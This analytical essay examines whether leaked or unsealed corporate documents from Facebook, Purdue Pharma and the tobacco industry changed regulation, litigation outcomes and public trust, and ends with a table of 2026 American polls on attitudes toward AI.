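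Douek had predicted this difficulty, saying the First Amendment would make it very hard to stop platforms from hosting diet content, even if everyone agreed that it harmed some girls. Jonathan Zittrain, another Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law School that nothing Facebook was doing was necessarily illegal, and that rules for older children would also face First Amendment challenges. California enacted a law on designing apps for children in September 2022, but a federal judge blocked it a year later on free speech grounds. As with the FDA's tobacco rule, internal documents could not remove the legal obstacle.

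Douek preferred a proposal by Nate Persily of Stanford to let outside researchers study the data behind the leaked research. Senators put forward a bill along these lines, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in December 2021. It has made even less progress than KOSA.

### The Digital Services Act before and after Haugen

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020, nine months before the Journal's first article. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament on 8 November 2021. Parliament adopted its position in January 2022, negotiators agreed on a text in April, and the Act became law that October. The leak therefore did not start the legislation, but comparing the proposal with the final Act shows where the leak may have changed it.

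| Subject | Proposal, December 2020 | Final Act, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request a platform's internal data | Vetted researchers at academic institutions | Vetted researchers at non-profit research organisations, which may include civil society groups |
| What they may study | Systemic risks from the platform | The same risks, and whether the platform's remedies work |
| Data already visible to the public | No special right | Prompt access, including for researchers at non-profit groups |
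| Trade secrets | The platform may ask the regulator to change a request | The same, but commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of necessary data |
| Harm to minors and public health | A listed risk if someone manipulates the service | A listed risk in itself, alongside serious harm to mental well-being |
| Advertising to minors | No ban | No advertising based on profiles of their personal data |

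All the changes are in the direction Haugen wanted. The one in the fifth row most closely matches her documents. The final wording plainly covers Instagram's effect on a girl's view of her body, which would have fitted awkwardly among the risks listed in the proposal because the harm can occur without anyone manipulating the service.

But there are other explanations. Members of the European Parliament had filed more than 2,000 amendments by the summer of 2021, and researchers had been lobbying for wider access since the proposal came out. In August 2021, a month before the leak, Facebook shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, which gave Europeans a fresh reason to want a legal right to data. The leak most likely contributed by making these amendments harder to bargain away in the winter of 2021, when companies were lobbying against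 them. The size of that effect is hard to measure because keeping an existing amendment leaves less evidence than writing a new one.

AIWI's statement that Haugen's evidence "fed into" the Act is fair only in a limited sense, because the Act's basic structure was already in the 2020 proposal. That proposal required very large platforms to assess their own risks, pay for an independent audit and open data to vetted researchers.

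In practice, access came slowly. The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, almost four years after Haugen spoke in Brussels. Five days earlier, the Commission had announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get even public data. In December 2025 it fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The rules address Haugen's complaint that only Facebook could see how its systems worked, but someone still has to make the company comply.

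### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain had started even earlier, announcing its plan for a duty of care in April 2019. This came after the father of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14, spoke publicly about the posts on suicide and self-harm she had seen on Instagram. The draft bill that ministers published in May 2021 already required companies to assess the risks their services posed to children, including the part their algorithms played.

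Haugen gave evidence to the parliamentary committee examining the draft on 25 October 2021, and the committee drew on her evidence in its report that December. The draft required companies to assess risks and keep records. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, also requires the largest platforms to publish summaries of those assessments, including the ones about children. This change fits the leak closely because it addresses the problem of companies studying a harm without disclosing what they find.

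Even the publication requirement has a plausible cause other than the leak. The government announced it in November 2022, two months after a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly Russell's death "in a more than minimal way". The inquest had examined material from her own Instagram account, which ministers may well have found more persuasive than a leaked slide about a survey.

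Haugen's evidence changed almost nothing about researchers' access to data. Both the draft and the final Act required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write a report on the subject. Parliament gave ministers the power to create an access scheme only in June 2025, through a different law. The Act's duties to protect children came into force the following month.

Haugen testified in Washington, London and Brussels within five weeks, using the same papers. Britain and the European Union, which already had drafts, passed laws, while the United States, which began drafting because of her, has not. The leak therefore had the smallest role in creating the laws people most often credit to it. This pattern fits John Kingdon's account, in which an event creates an opportunity to pass proposals that already exist.

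### How the papers reached the courts

American lawsuits are the best evidence against the view that the leaks changed little. Plaintiffs in dozens of child safety cases drew heavily on the leaked papers, according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The plaintiffs included a 13-year-old in Colorado with suicidal thoughts, an 18-year-old in Alabama who needed medical treatment, and Seattle's school district, which wanted money to deal with its pupils' mental health crises. The Colorado complaint used the leaked slides to argue that Meta knew its products harmed children and should have warned parents or changed the design.

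Some of the less famous papers were more useful than the slides. In one internal discussion, a researcher estimated that 70% of reported exploitation of minors by adults on Facebook could be traced to "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. A colleague proposed switching it off for children. Lawyers for a girl whom adults had groomed online cited this exchange. Much like the crash tests in the Pinto case, it involves a particular feature and a fix suggested at the time. Facebook has since stopped recommending children's accounts to adults, and has said the papers were taken out of context.

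The leak helped these plaintiffs largely because they could use it when they filed their complaints. An American court can dismiss a suit before discovery if the complaint does not contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. The leaked papers supplied those facts, and plaintiffs whose suits survived could seek the rest through discovery.

State governments followed a similar path. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the states' investigation of Meta followed newspaper articles, beginning with the Journal's. The attorneys general cited the reports about Instagram research when they announced the investigation in November 2021, which is better evidence that the leak influenced them than the timing alone. But they were already worried in May 2021, four months before the leak, when 44 attorneys general wrote to Zuckerberg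 asking him to abandon the children's Instagram.

### The March 2026 verdicts and the jurors' documents

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading the public about child sexual exploitation and mental health on its platforms. The penalty was $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state had sought. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* quotes a juror, Linda Payton, who said the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected and then imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which works out at 75,000 violations.

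The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from eleven. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, or $4.2 million. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Meta and Google pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which never listed social media as a cause. The jury only had to find that the apps were a substantial factor, not the only cause.

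Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes two of the internal documents the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury. According to one, the company had to attract teens while they were still preteens if it wanted to "win big with teens". According to the other, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. In New Mexico, jurors saw a large collection of Meta's correspondence and reports on child safety.

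The trial coverage does not identify the source of these documents, and their subject doesn't settle the question, because the Journal had also found plans to attract preteens in Haugen's papers. Most of them are much more likely to have come from discovery than from Haugen. By 2026 lawyers had spent years obtaining Meta's files, and they questioned Zuckerberg about messages between executives, whereas Haugen had mostly copied research and staff discussions. New Mexico had also gathered its own evidence. According to *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026), the state's investigators had created accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received and how Meta responded. The state might well have brought that case even if Haugen had never leaked anything.

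The pattern resembles that of tobacco, where a small leak came first and a far larger court disclosure had most of the effect. But the Facebook leak seems to have mattered more than the tobacco leak. Lawyers were already suing cigarette companies when the Brown & Williamson papers came out, while the large wave of suits over teenagers and social media began only after the Journal's articles.

### Appeals, and a settlement

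Neither verdict is secure. In early June, the Los Angeles trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube is also appealing, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The hardest question for the higher courts is probably whether a feed's design can be separated from the posts in it. If it can't, Section 230 may protect the companies, and thousands of similar suits would be at risk of failing.

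In the New Mexico case, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta on 6 August to pay another $567 million. He also ordered it to limit addictive features, check ages better and do more against child exploitation. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts the total at $942 million and reports that Meta will appeal and can ask to delay payment until the appeal is over. Meta's share price hardly moved, and the total is less than six days of its 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion.

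The settlement that followed is harder to dismiss. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August, the first of 29 that had sued together in 2023. On 26 August, about a week into the trial and before Zuckerberg had testified, the states announced that Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with nearly all of them. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, quotes law professor James Speta, who thought the March defeats had helped persuade Meta to settle. New Mexico did not join the settlement, so its judgment and the appeal are separate from it.

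*Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) sets out terms that go further than rules Congress has failed for years to agree on. If a court approves them, Meta will limit children to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with compulsory pauses. It will also have to block their feeds from midnight to 6 a.m., hide "like" counts from teenagers and turn off filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check the results for five years and, according to Smalley, will have wide access to the company's information and the right to take concerns to the states.

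In October 2026, a court ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case that is easily confused with this one. Picchi explains in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers* that the case arose from the harvesting of data from about 87 million profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A whistleblower had exposed that scandal in March 2018, more than eight years before the order.

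By the end of 2022, Haugen's leak had resulted in one paused app, some additions to a European law and many complaints. By September 2026, the results also included a settlement worth more than a quarter of Meta's annual profit. The view that leaks change little is right about Congress and about the long wait for results. But it is wrong to treat Congress as the only place where a leak can have an effect, or to judge the outcome after a year.

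### Where the four views part

People who think leaks bring overdue regulation can disagree with sceptics about what caused the same settlement. The first group points to the attorneys general citing the Journal in 2021, while sceptics point to the letter the attorneys general had already sent that May and to the undercover accounts in New Mexico.

Even when a leak leads to a rule, the rule may do little good. Haugen's papers described harm from social comparison, which the ban on surgery filters plainly addresses. The benefit of banning visible "like" counts is less clear, because the Journal's 2021 article on those papers reported that Facebook had tested hiding the counts and had seen no change in users' overall well-being. People who worry about panic would ask why states are now imposing a remedy that had shown no overall benefit in the leaked research. One possible answer is that the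 company tested this change alone, whereas the settlement alters many features together.

Public trust need not follow policy. People may stop believing a company even if no law has restricted its conduct, or tell pollsters they distrust it while still using its apps every day. If the cycle Downs described also applies to opinion, trust should recover as news coverage fades, but if leaks do lasting damage, trust should stay low even after the company has changed its product.

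The views also differ on whether a company should publish its research before it leaks. Facebook surveyed teenagers in 2019, the public heard about it in 2021, and juries began ruling on such evidence in 2026. Planned disclosure could have removed the two-year wait before the public heard and perhaps shortened the wait for rulings, but the prospect of publishing might also have kept the company from running the survey at all.

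## Did opioid policy follow the documents or the deaths?

The first evidence that an American state obtained from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, stayed sealed for twelve years, compared with the two years that Facebook kept its survey of teenagers private. During those twelve years, governments made many rules about opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine, heroin and oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin. Opioids are therefore a useful test of whether documents cause policy, because rules made while the documents were sealed probably had some other cause.

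### Twelve years in a courthouse vault

Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996 as a slow-release pill that relieved pain for 12 hours. West Virginia sued in 2001, accusing the company of misleading doctors about the risks. According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), Purdue gave the state's lawyers thousands of pages of memos, sales notes and marketing plans under a confidentiality order. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens relied on that evidence to rule that a jury could hear the case. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million, and Stephens left the papers sealed. State law required him to weigh secrecy against the public interest and explain his decision. He told Reuters he sealed the case because both sides asked him to. In suits filed between 2001 and 2007, at least 16 other judges let parties seal Purdue's documents and gave no explanation.

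In May 2016 the Los Angeles Times published findings from three decades of internal Purdue documents, many of them from sealed court files, according to MinnPost's *OxyContin's 12-hour problem* (2016). Purdue had known from its own studies and from doctors' complaints that OxyContin wore off early in many patients. Those patients could go into withdrawal before their next pill, a cycle that encourages addiction. The Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin Files* include a 1996 letter in which a regional manager wanted sales staff to talk doctors out of prescribing the pill every eight hours. In a memo that year, "It's Bonus Time in the Neighborhood", a manager told staff to promote stronger doses. Purdue disputed the newspaper's findings and pointed out that the FDA had approved OxyContin for 12-hour use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maker of painkiller OxyContin loses legal battle to keep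 lawsuit records secret* (2016).

Stephens then began releasing his sealed records to news organisations that asked for them. Kentucky's records took longer to come out. The state had settled with Purdue for $24 million in December 2015, and its attorney general had agreed to destroy the state's copies of 17 million pages. Some of the same papers remained in a rural courthouse, and the health news site STAT asked a judge to unseal them. STAT won in May 2016 and again on appeal in December 2018 (Armstrong and Joseph, *Purdue's secret OxyContin papers should be released, appeals court rules*, 2018). Kentucky's Supreme Court declined to review the case in August 2019 (WUKY, *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public*, 2019). The Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents* now holds 281 documents from the case.

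That archive belongs to Johns Hopkins University and UCSF, which also keeps the tobacco papers. It opened in 2021 with 3,300 documents. Bulk releases began the next year, when the archive added 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, a bankrupt maker of generic opioids (Kurtzman, 2022, *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*).

Purdue's bulk release of documents has taken the longest. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and in 2021 a judge approved a settlement that included a public collection of its documents. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the settlement in June 2024 because of the legal protection it gave Purdue's owners, the Sackler family. The ruling also ended the settlement's terms for the documents, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

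A court confirmed a new $7.4 billion plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. Purdue and the Sacklers must now make public more than 30 million documents about their opioid business, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *$7.4 Billion Settlement With Purdue Pharma And Sackler Family Goes Into Effect*. Purdue Pharma (2025) said the release would include privileged documents, which tobacco companies gave up only after years of litigation. The two universities will keep the collection, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A 14-member board will oversee the collection, which Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* puts at about 100 million pages. The documents had not yet been released when the settlement took effect.

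### Most of the rules came first

| Date | Documents | Rules and official action |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | West Virginia sues and obtains papers in confidence | FDA changes OxyContin's label |
| 2004 | West Virginia settles and its evidence stays sealed | |
| 2007 | | Purdue pleads guilty to misleading marketing and pays about $600 million |
| October 2014 | | Government puts tighter controls on hydrocodone combination pills |
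| March 2016 | | Federal guideline on prescribing opioids |
| May 2016 | Los Angeles Times report; Kentucky judge orders release | |
| Early 2019 | Massachusetts judge releases the state's full complaint against Purdue | |
| April 2019 | | FDA warns against stopping opioids suddenly |
| August 2019 | Purdue loses its last appeal in Kentucky | |
| May 2022 | 1.4 million Mallinckrodt documents | |
| November 2022 | | Revised federal guideline |
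| May 2026 | Purdue settlement requires release of 30 million documents | Same settlement bars Purdue's successor from marketing opioids |

The most influential of these rules was a formally voluntary guideline for doctors treating chronic pain outside cancer and end-of-life care. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published it on 15 March 2016. The CDC advised doctors to try other treatments before opioids and to start with low doses. It also advised them not to raise a patient's dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day without careful justification.

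The CDC guideline came out about seven weeks before the Los Angeles Times article, and the agency had circulated a draft the previous year. It relied on clinical studies and overdose statistics. The agency had found no study showing that, after a year or more, opioids relieved chronic pain better than other treatments or no treatment. By 2014 opioid overdoses were killing more than 28,000 Americans a year, so the agency could see there was a problem without internal company documents. The day before the guideline appeared, the governor of Massachusetts signed a law limiting most first opioid prescriptions to seven days.

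Some information about Purdue had reached the public earlier. Government auditors reported in 2003 that the company had doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001. In its 2007 guilty plea, Purdue admitted that it had lied about how easily people could abuse OxyContin. The drug's sales still grew, passing $2 billion in 2008, according to Reuters, and reaching $3.1 billion in 2010.

The documents had a much greater effect in court. Reuters found that many later lawsuits against Purdue cited the Los Angeles Times report and the original records. The rule that most clearly matches the documents is the marketing ban in the 2026 settlement, since the documents were largely about marketing. But Purdue had stopped promoting opioids to doctors in 2018, so the ban mainly prevents its successor from starting again.

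*The Opioid Industry Documents Archive*, a commentary on the collection, suggests that some readers may see the Mallinckrodt papers as one more case of corporate misconduct, while others may expect the evidence to drive "critical policy change". The dates of changes to prescribing rules give little support to that expectation.

### What Purdue's focus groups revealed to economists

The documents' best contribution so far may be to research. Economists studying the opioid crisis had struggled to separate OxyContin's effects from everything else that changed in the 1990s, because Purdue launched the drug in every state at once. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) used Purdue's own records to find a way to do this. They used public records requests to get unsealed documents from Florida, Washington and West Virginia, including the 1995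 launch plan and the focus group research behind it.

The papers repeatedly mention "triplicate" states. Doctors there had to write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs on three-copy state forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's researchers concluded that OxyContin "should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Five states had such programmes when OxyContin went on sale: California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas.

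Alpert and colleagues treated this difference as a natural experiment and used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the overdose death rate changed after 1996 in the other states, then subtracted the change in the five triplicate states to remove national trends that affected both groups equally. The result is the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. The triplicate states started with higher death rates, but the two groups' rates had moved roughly in parallel before 1996, which supports that assumption.

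| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in non-triplicate states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001 to 2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011 to 2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The percentages show the extra deaths as a share of the rate expected if those states had also required the forms. In the first period, the actual rate was about 5.5 per 100,000. Subtracting the extra 1.3 leaves an expected rate of about 4.2, and 1.3 is 31% of 4.2. Alpert and colleagues estimate that, from 1996 to 2017, the non-triplicate states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths, and 45% fewer from opioids, with triplicate programmes in place when OxyContin was launched.

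The study tested whether the forms might have saved lives by making doctors cautious, whatever Purdue did. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994, so if the forms had created lasting habits of caution, overdose deaths there should have stayed relatively low. They instead rose almost exactly as in states that had never used the forms, which points to Purdue's marketing. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that mostly didn't require the forms, were also nearly identical in states with and without triplicate programmes.

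The evidence is weakest on the marketing itself. Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state figures on what Purdue spent in the 1990s. Market researchers recommended avoiding triplicate states, but that doesn't prove the company did so. Federal data from 2013 to 2016 show that Purdue paid doctors 44% to 71% more per resident in the other states to promote OxyContin, but that was almost two decades after the launch. The five triplicate states are also a small comparison group, although the result does not depend on any one of them. Almost every one had slower growth in overdose deaths than all of its neighbours.

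The study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, suggests that an unpopular form from before the crisis protected people better than most of the rules that came later. All five states had dropped the form by 2004, mostly in favor of electronic monitoring, without knowing that Purdue had identified it as a barrier to selling OxyContin. Immediate publication of the West Virginia papers would still have come too late for most of these states, because four had dropped the form by the end of 2001.

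### When doctors cut doses too fast

The 2016 guideline was voluntary. Its advice about 90 milligrams applied to raising a dose, and it recommended reducing doses gradually. But insurers, pharmacies and state legislatures turned its numbers into limits, and some doctors cut or stopped opioids for patients who had taken high doses for years. By the end of 2018, more than thirty states had laws restricting opioid prescriptions, though most of these dealt with new patients.

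Prescribing had been falling since 2012. Amy Bohnert and colleagues (2018) found that the monthly fall in prescriptions more than doubled after the guideline, from about 23 to 57 per 100,000 people. That could be good if doctors were only avoiding unnecessary prescriptions, but a sudden cut can bring withdrawal, worse pain and despair to people whose bodies have adapted to the drug, and some turn to street drugs.

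Tami Mark and William Parish (2019) studied 494 Medicaid patients in Vermont who had stopped taking high doses of opioids. Half went from a high dose to nothing within a day, and 49% later had an opioid-related hospital stay or emergency visit. Elizabeth Oliva and colleagues (2020) followed nearly 1.4 million patients of the veterans' health system and found a higher risk of death from overdose or suicide after treatment stopped. The risk increased with the length of treatment. Among patients who stopped after more than 400 days, it was almost seven times as high as among similar patients who continued.

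Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high opioid doses. Patients whose doses were reduced had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses were not. They also had more than twice as many mental health crises, 7.6 compared with 3.3 per 100 person-years. The risk was higher when doses were reduced faster.

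Doctors may reduce doses because they already see signs of trouble, which would make the reductions look more dangerous than they are. Marc Larochelle and colleagues (2022) tried to limit this problem by studying only patients with no sign of opioid misuse. Over 11 months, 1.10% of those on reduced doses had an overdose or suicide event, against 0.96% of those on stable doses. This difference is much smaller than in the earlier studies, but it still does not support forced reductions as a safety measure.

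The people who wrote the CDC's opioid guideline warned in April 2019 that it was being misapplied, and the FDA warned doctors the same month about stopping opioids suddenly. In November 2022 the CDC published a revised guideline. The agency took the numerical dose limits out of the main recommendations and said the recommendations should not become inflexible rules. For patients who had taken opioids for a year or more, it suggested reducing the dose by 10% a month or more slowly.

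### Did the documents have any part in it?

The documents probably had little to do with the sudden dose reductions or their correction. The number that insurers and states adopted came from the guideline, not from Purdue's files. The 2022 revision responded to studies of patients, complaints from people in pain and evidence that others had misused the first version. The documents did feed lawsuits and news coverage, which may have made doctors more afraid to prescribe. That effect is hard to separate from the guideline's because the documents and the guideline came out within weeks of each other.

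A careful reader of the papers might even have been more cautious about sudden cuts. Their most famous finding was that patients suffered when a dose wore off a few hours early, which should have suggested that people who lost the drug altogether could suffer too.

Opioid policy in the late 2010s did follow the deaths, but it was partly out of date because it concentrated on prescription opioids, which had driven the first wave of deaths. Many people who had misused OxyContin moved to heroin after Purdue made the pill harder to crush in 2010, and dealers later mixed in fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid. *Methadone Treatment Gap in Tennessee*, a review of treatment services, reports that efforts to limit prescribing cut it by 46.4% in a decade while overdose deaths kept rising. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (Powell, 2025) reports more than 107,000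 overdose deaths in 2023, over 75% of them involving opioids. Tighter prescribing could still prevent new addictions, but it could do little for people already buying fentanyl.

### The price of a sealed settlement

Reuters counted 245,000 overdose deaths between the sealing of the West Virginia evidence and its publication. This figure is not an estimate of the lives that disclosure would have saved, because it includes deaths from heroin and fentanyl, and because many people would have taken OxyContin regardless of news coverage.

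The FDA also knew more than the sealing of the documents suggests, so for the regulator, at least, lack of evidence was only part of the problem. In 2004 Connecticut's attorney general sent it a petition describing alarm inside Purdue at doctors who prescribed the pill more than twice a day. That same year, Purdue's lawyers told the agency that the company would keep promoting 12-hour dosing, partly for "competitive advantage".

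Doctors and patients needed the papers more. A doctor who knew that the drug often wore off early could have recognised that a patient asking for the next pill was in withdrawal, and might have distrusted a sales representative who recommended a larger dose. Doctors and patients did not learn this from the 2007 guilty plea, which concerned crushed pills and claims about abuse.

Everyone in the courtroom had a reason to accept secrecy. Purdue protected its reputation, the state's lawyers got their evidence without a long fight, and the judge cleared a case from his list. Nobody was there to object on the public's behalf. Reuters examined the 115 largest groups of federal product lawsuits over 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence about health or safety in about half. In 85% of the cases where it found such sealing, the judge gave no reason.

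Abolishing confidentiality would lead companies to expect publication and contest every request for documents, as the tobacco companies did in Minnesota. A narrower remedy would let lawyers share safety evidence with regulators while a case continues. In 2010 a federal judge in Mississippi refused to let a lawyer send the FDA 21 of Purdue's documents. Purdue later said that the agency already had "all or most" of them. If so, sharing them would have done the company little harm. The federal road safety agency asked judges in 2016 to allow this kind of sharing, but the FDA had made no similar request by 2019.

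A judge could also review the secrecy when the parties settle, since both sides have the evidence they need by then. The review would have to come before anyone destroys copies, which Kentucky agreed to do. Mountain State Spotlight's *For 20 years Purdue Pharma has kept OxyContin records sealed* (2021) found that OxyContin records in another West Virginia courthouse were still secret five years after the publicity of 2016.

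## What leaks do to public trust

A doctor who believed Purdue's sales representatives about 12-hour dosing trusted a company that did not deserve that trust. Trust is the belief that a person or company is honest or competent in a particular matter, and trustworthiness is whether they merit that belief. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that societies should want well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. By that standard, a leak does some good when it lowers trust in a dishonest company.

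Opinion polls measure trust but not whether it is well placed. In 1992 many women rightly stopped trusting Dow Corning to test its implants, and many also concluded, probably wrongly, that silicone had caused their illness. A poll on trust in the company would have counted both groups the same way.

Leaks also expose companies unevenly, because only a company that studies its product's harms has findings to leak. Even if the public is right to distrust that company, it may be wrong to think better of a rival that did no research.

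### Facebook had little trust left to lose

The earlier Cambridge Analytica scandal seems to have hurt trust in Facebook more than Haugen's leak did. The Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, surveyed about 3,000 Facebook users and found that the share who agreed the company was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018, a few weeks after the scandal broke. Some of that drop was probably momentary anger, but there was little sign of a recovery by November 2018, when a Harris Poll reported by Fortune (2018) found that only 22% of Americans trusted Facebook with their personal information, compared with 49% for Amazon.

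Three years later, after Haugen's leak, the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School asked internet users how far they trusted Facebook to handle their personal information responsibly. The university's *Americans widely distrust Facebook, TikTok and Instagram with their data* reports that 72% answered "not much" or "not at all". The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so they can't measure a change precisely. But trust was already so low that a collapse in late 2021 is unlikely.

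Repeated surveys show a similar pattern. On 7 October 2021, two days after Haugen's Senate testimony, Piacenza (2021) reported that Facebook's reputation had been sliding for years, based on tracking data from the polling firm Morning Consult. Early data suggested that most consumers saw the new scandal as "another drop in the bucket". Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes a survey that questioned the same people in mid-2018 and again between July and October 2021. Their confidence in technology companies fell more than their confidence in any other type of institution. However, most of the time between the two rounds, and some of the second-round interviews, came before the leak.

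That overlap could be useful because political scientists sometimes compare people who answered a survey just before an unexpected event with people who answered just after it. The method works if the two groups are otherwise alike, which is often doubtful because people who answer late tend to be harder to reach. In August 2021, a month before the leak, a poll by CGO (2021), a research centre at Utah State University, asked people to rate their trust in organisations' use of their data from 1 to 5. The timing is also convenient, but nobody can reliably convert that scale into the Post's "not much" and "not at all".

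People kept using Facebook, which had about 1.93 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2021 and, after a very slight dip, 1.98 billion a year later. One user told the Post that "we can't really trust them" but that she could not give up Facebook and keep a normal social life, according to The Nation Thailand's *Americans widely distrust Facebook, TikTok and Instagram with their data, poll finds*. Usage is therefore a poor measure of trust when all of a person's friends use the product.

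The share price is no better as a measure of trust. It fell 59% in a year, from about $377 at the close on 13 September 2021, the day of the Journal's first article, to about $153. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 12% over the same period. But the shares hardly moved on the day the Instagram article appeared. They fell about 5% on 4 October, the day after Haugen's television interview, but a technical failure also took Facebook offline for about six hours that day. The largest fall, 26% in one day, came in February 2022, after Meta reported the dip in daily users and said that Apple's new privacy settings would cost it about $10 billion that year. By January 2024 the shares had passed their September 2021 price.

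### Tobacco and the "truth" campaign

Polls on the tobacco industry's honesty mostly started too late to measure the effect of the Brown & Williamson leak. The Harris Poll began asking Americans which industries they considered generally honest and trustworthy in 2003, nine years after the papers became public, and only a few percent chose tobacco. Most Americans had rejected the industry's main denial well before the leak. In Gallup polls, the share who said that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41% in 1954 to 71% in 1969 and 94% in 1990.

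There is better evidence of what happened when a campaign publicised the companies' conduct to discourage smoking. The 1998 national settlement paid for the new American Legacy Foundation, which launched a television campaign called "truth" in February 2000. Its ads told teenagers how cigarette companies had behaved, sometimes drawing on the companies' own documents, whereas most earlier anti-smoking advertising had warned them about their health. In one of the best-known ads, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

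Matthew Farrelly and colleagues published the main evaluation of the campaign in the American Journal of Public Health in 2005. The campaign bought national advertising, but the ads reached teenagers in some television markets much more often than in others. Farrelly's team compared smoking trends in markets with heavier and lighter exposure, using surveys of about 50,000 school students each spring from 1997 to 2002. Smoking fell faster where students had seen more of the ads, as expected if the ads worked.

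Student smoking fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. According to the evaluation, the campaign accounted for about 1.6 points of that 7.3-point decline, or 22%. In a second study, published in 2009, Farrelly and colleagues followed a group of young people over several years and estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from starting to smoke by 2004.

These are large effects for advertising, but the comparison has limits. Every market received the ads, and those with heavy exposure may have differed in other ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for. Cigarette prices also rose sharply after the settlement, and several states ran their own campaigns. The foundation's president co-wrote the 2005 study.

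It is even harder to attribute the success of the "truth" campaign to distrust of the companies. The ads were also fast, funny and aimed at rebellious teenagers, and a health message in the same style might have succeeded too. An earlier study by Farrelly's team compared "truth" with Philip Morris's own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". Teenagers who had seen the "truth" ads held stronger views against tobacco, while those who had seen the company's ads were more open to smoking. This result suggests that the message about company conduct worked better, but Philip Morris had little reason to make its ads persuasive.

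The cigarette companies evidently thought the attacks could hurt them. The settlement barred the foundation from "vilification" of tobacco companies, and one of them, Lorillard, accused the foundation of breaking that rule. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

The campaign began almost six years after the leak and depended on the settlement's money to show teenagers its message repeatedly. Few leaks get comparable publicity, and most of the public hears about a set of documents for a week or two, usually through headlines.

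### What Americans think of AI and the companies that make it

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did.

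| Pollster | Field dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 9% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | What will AI's impact on the US be over 10 years? | 39% | 18% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
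| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |

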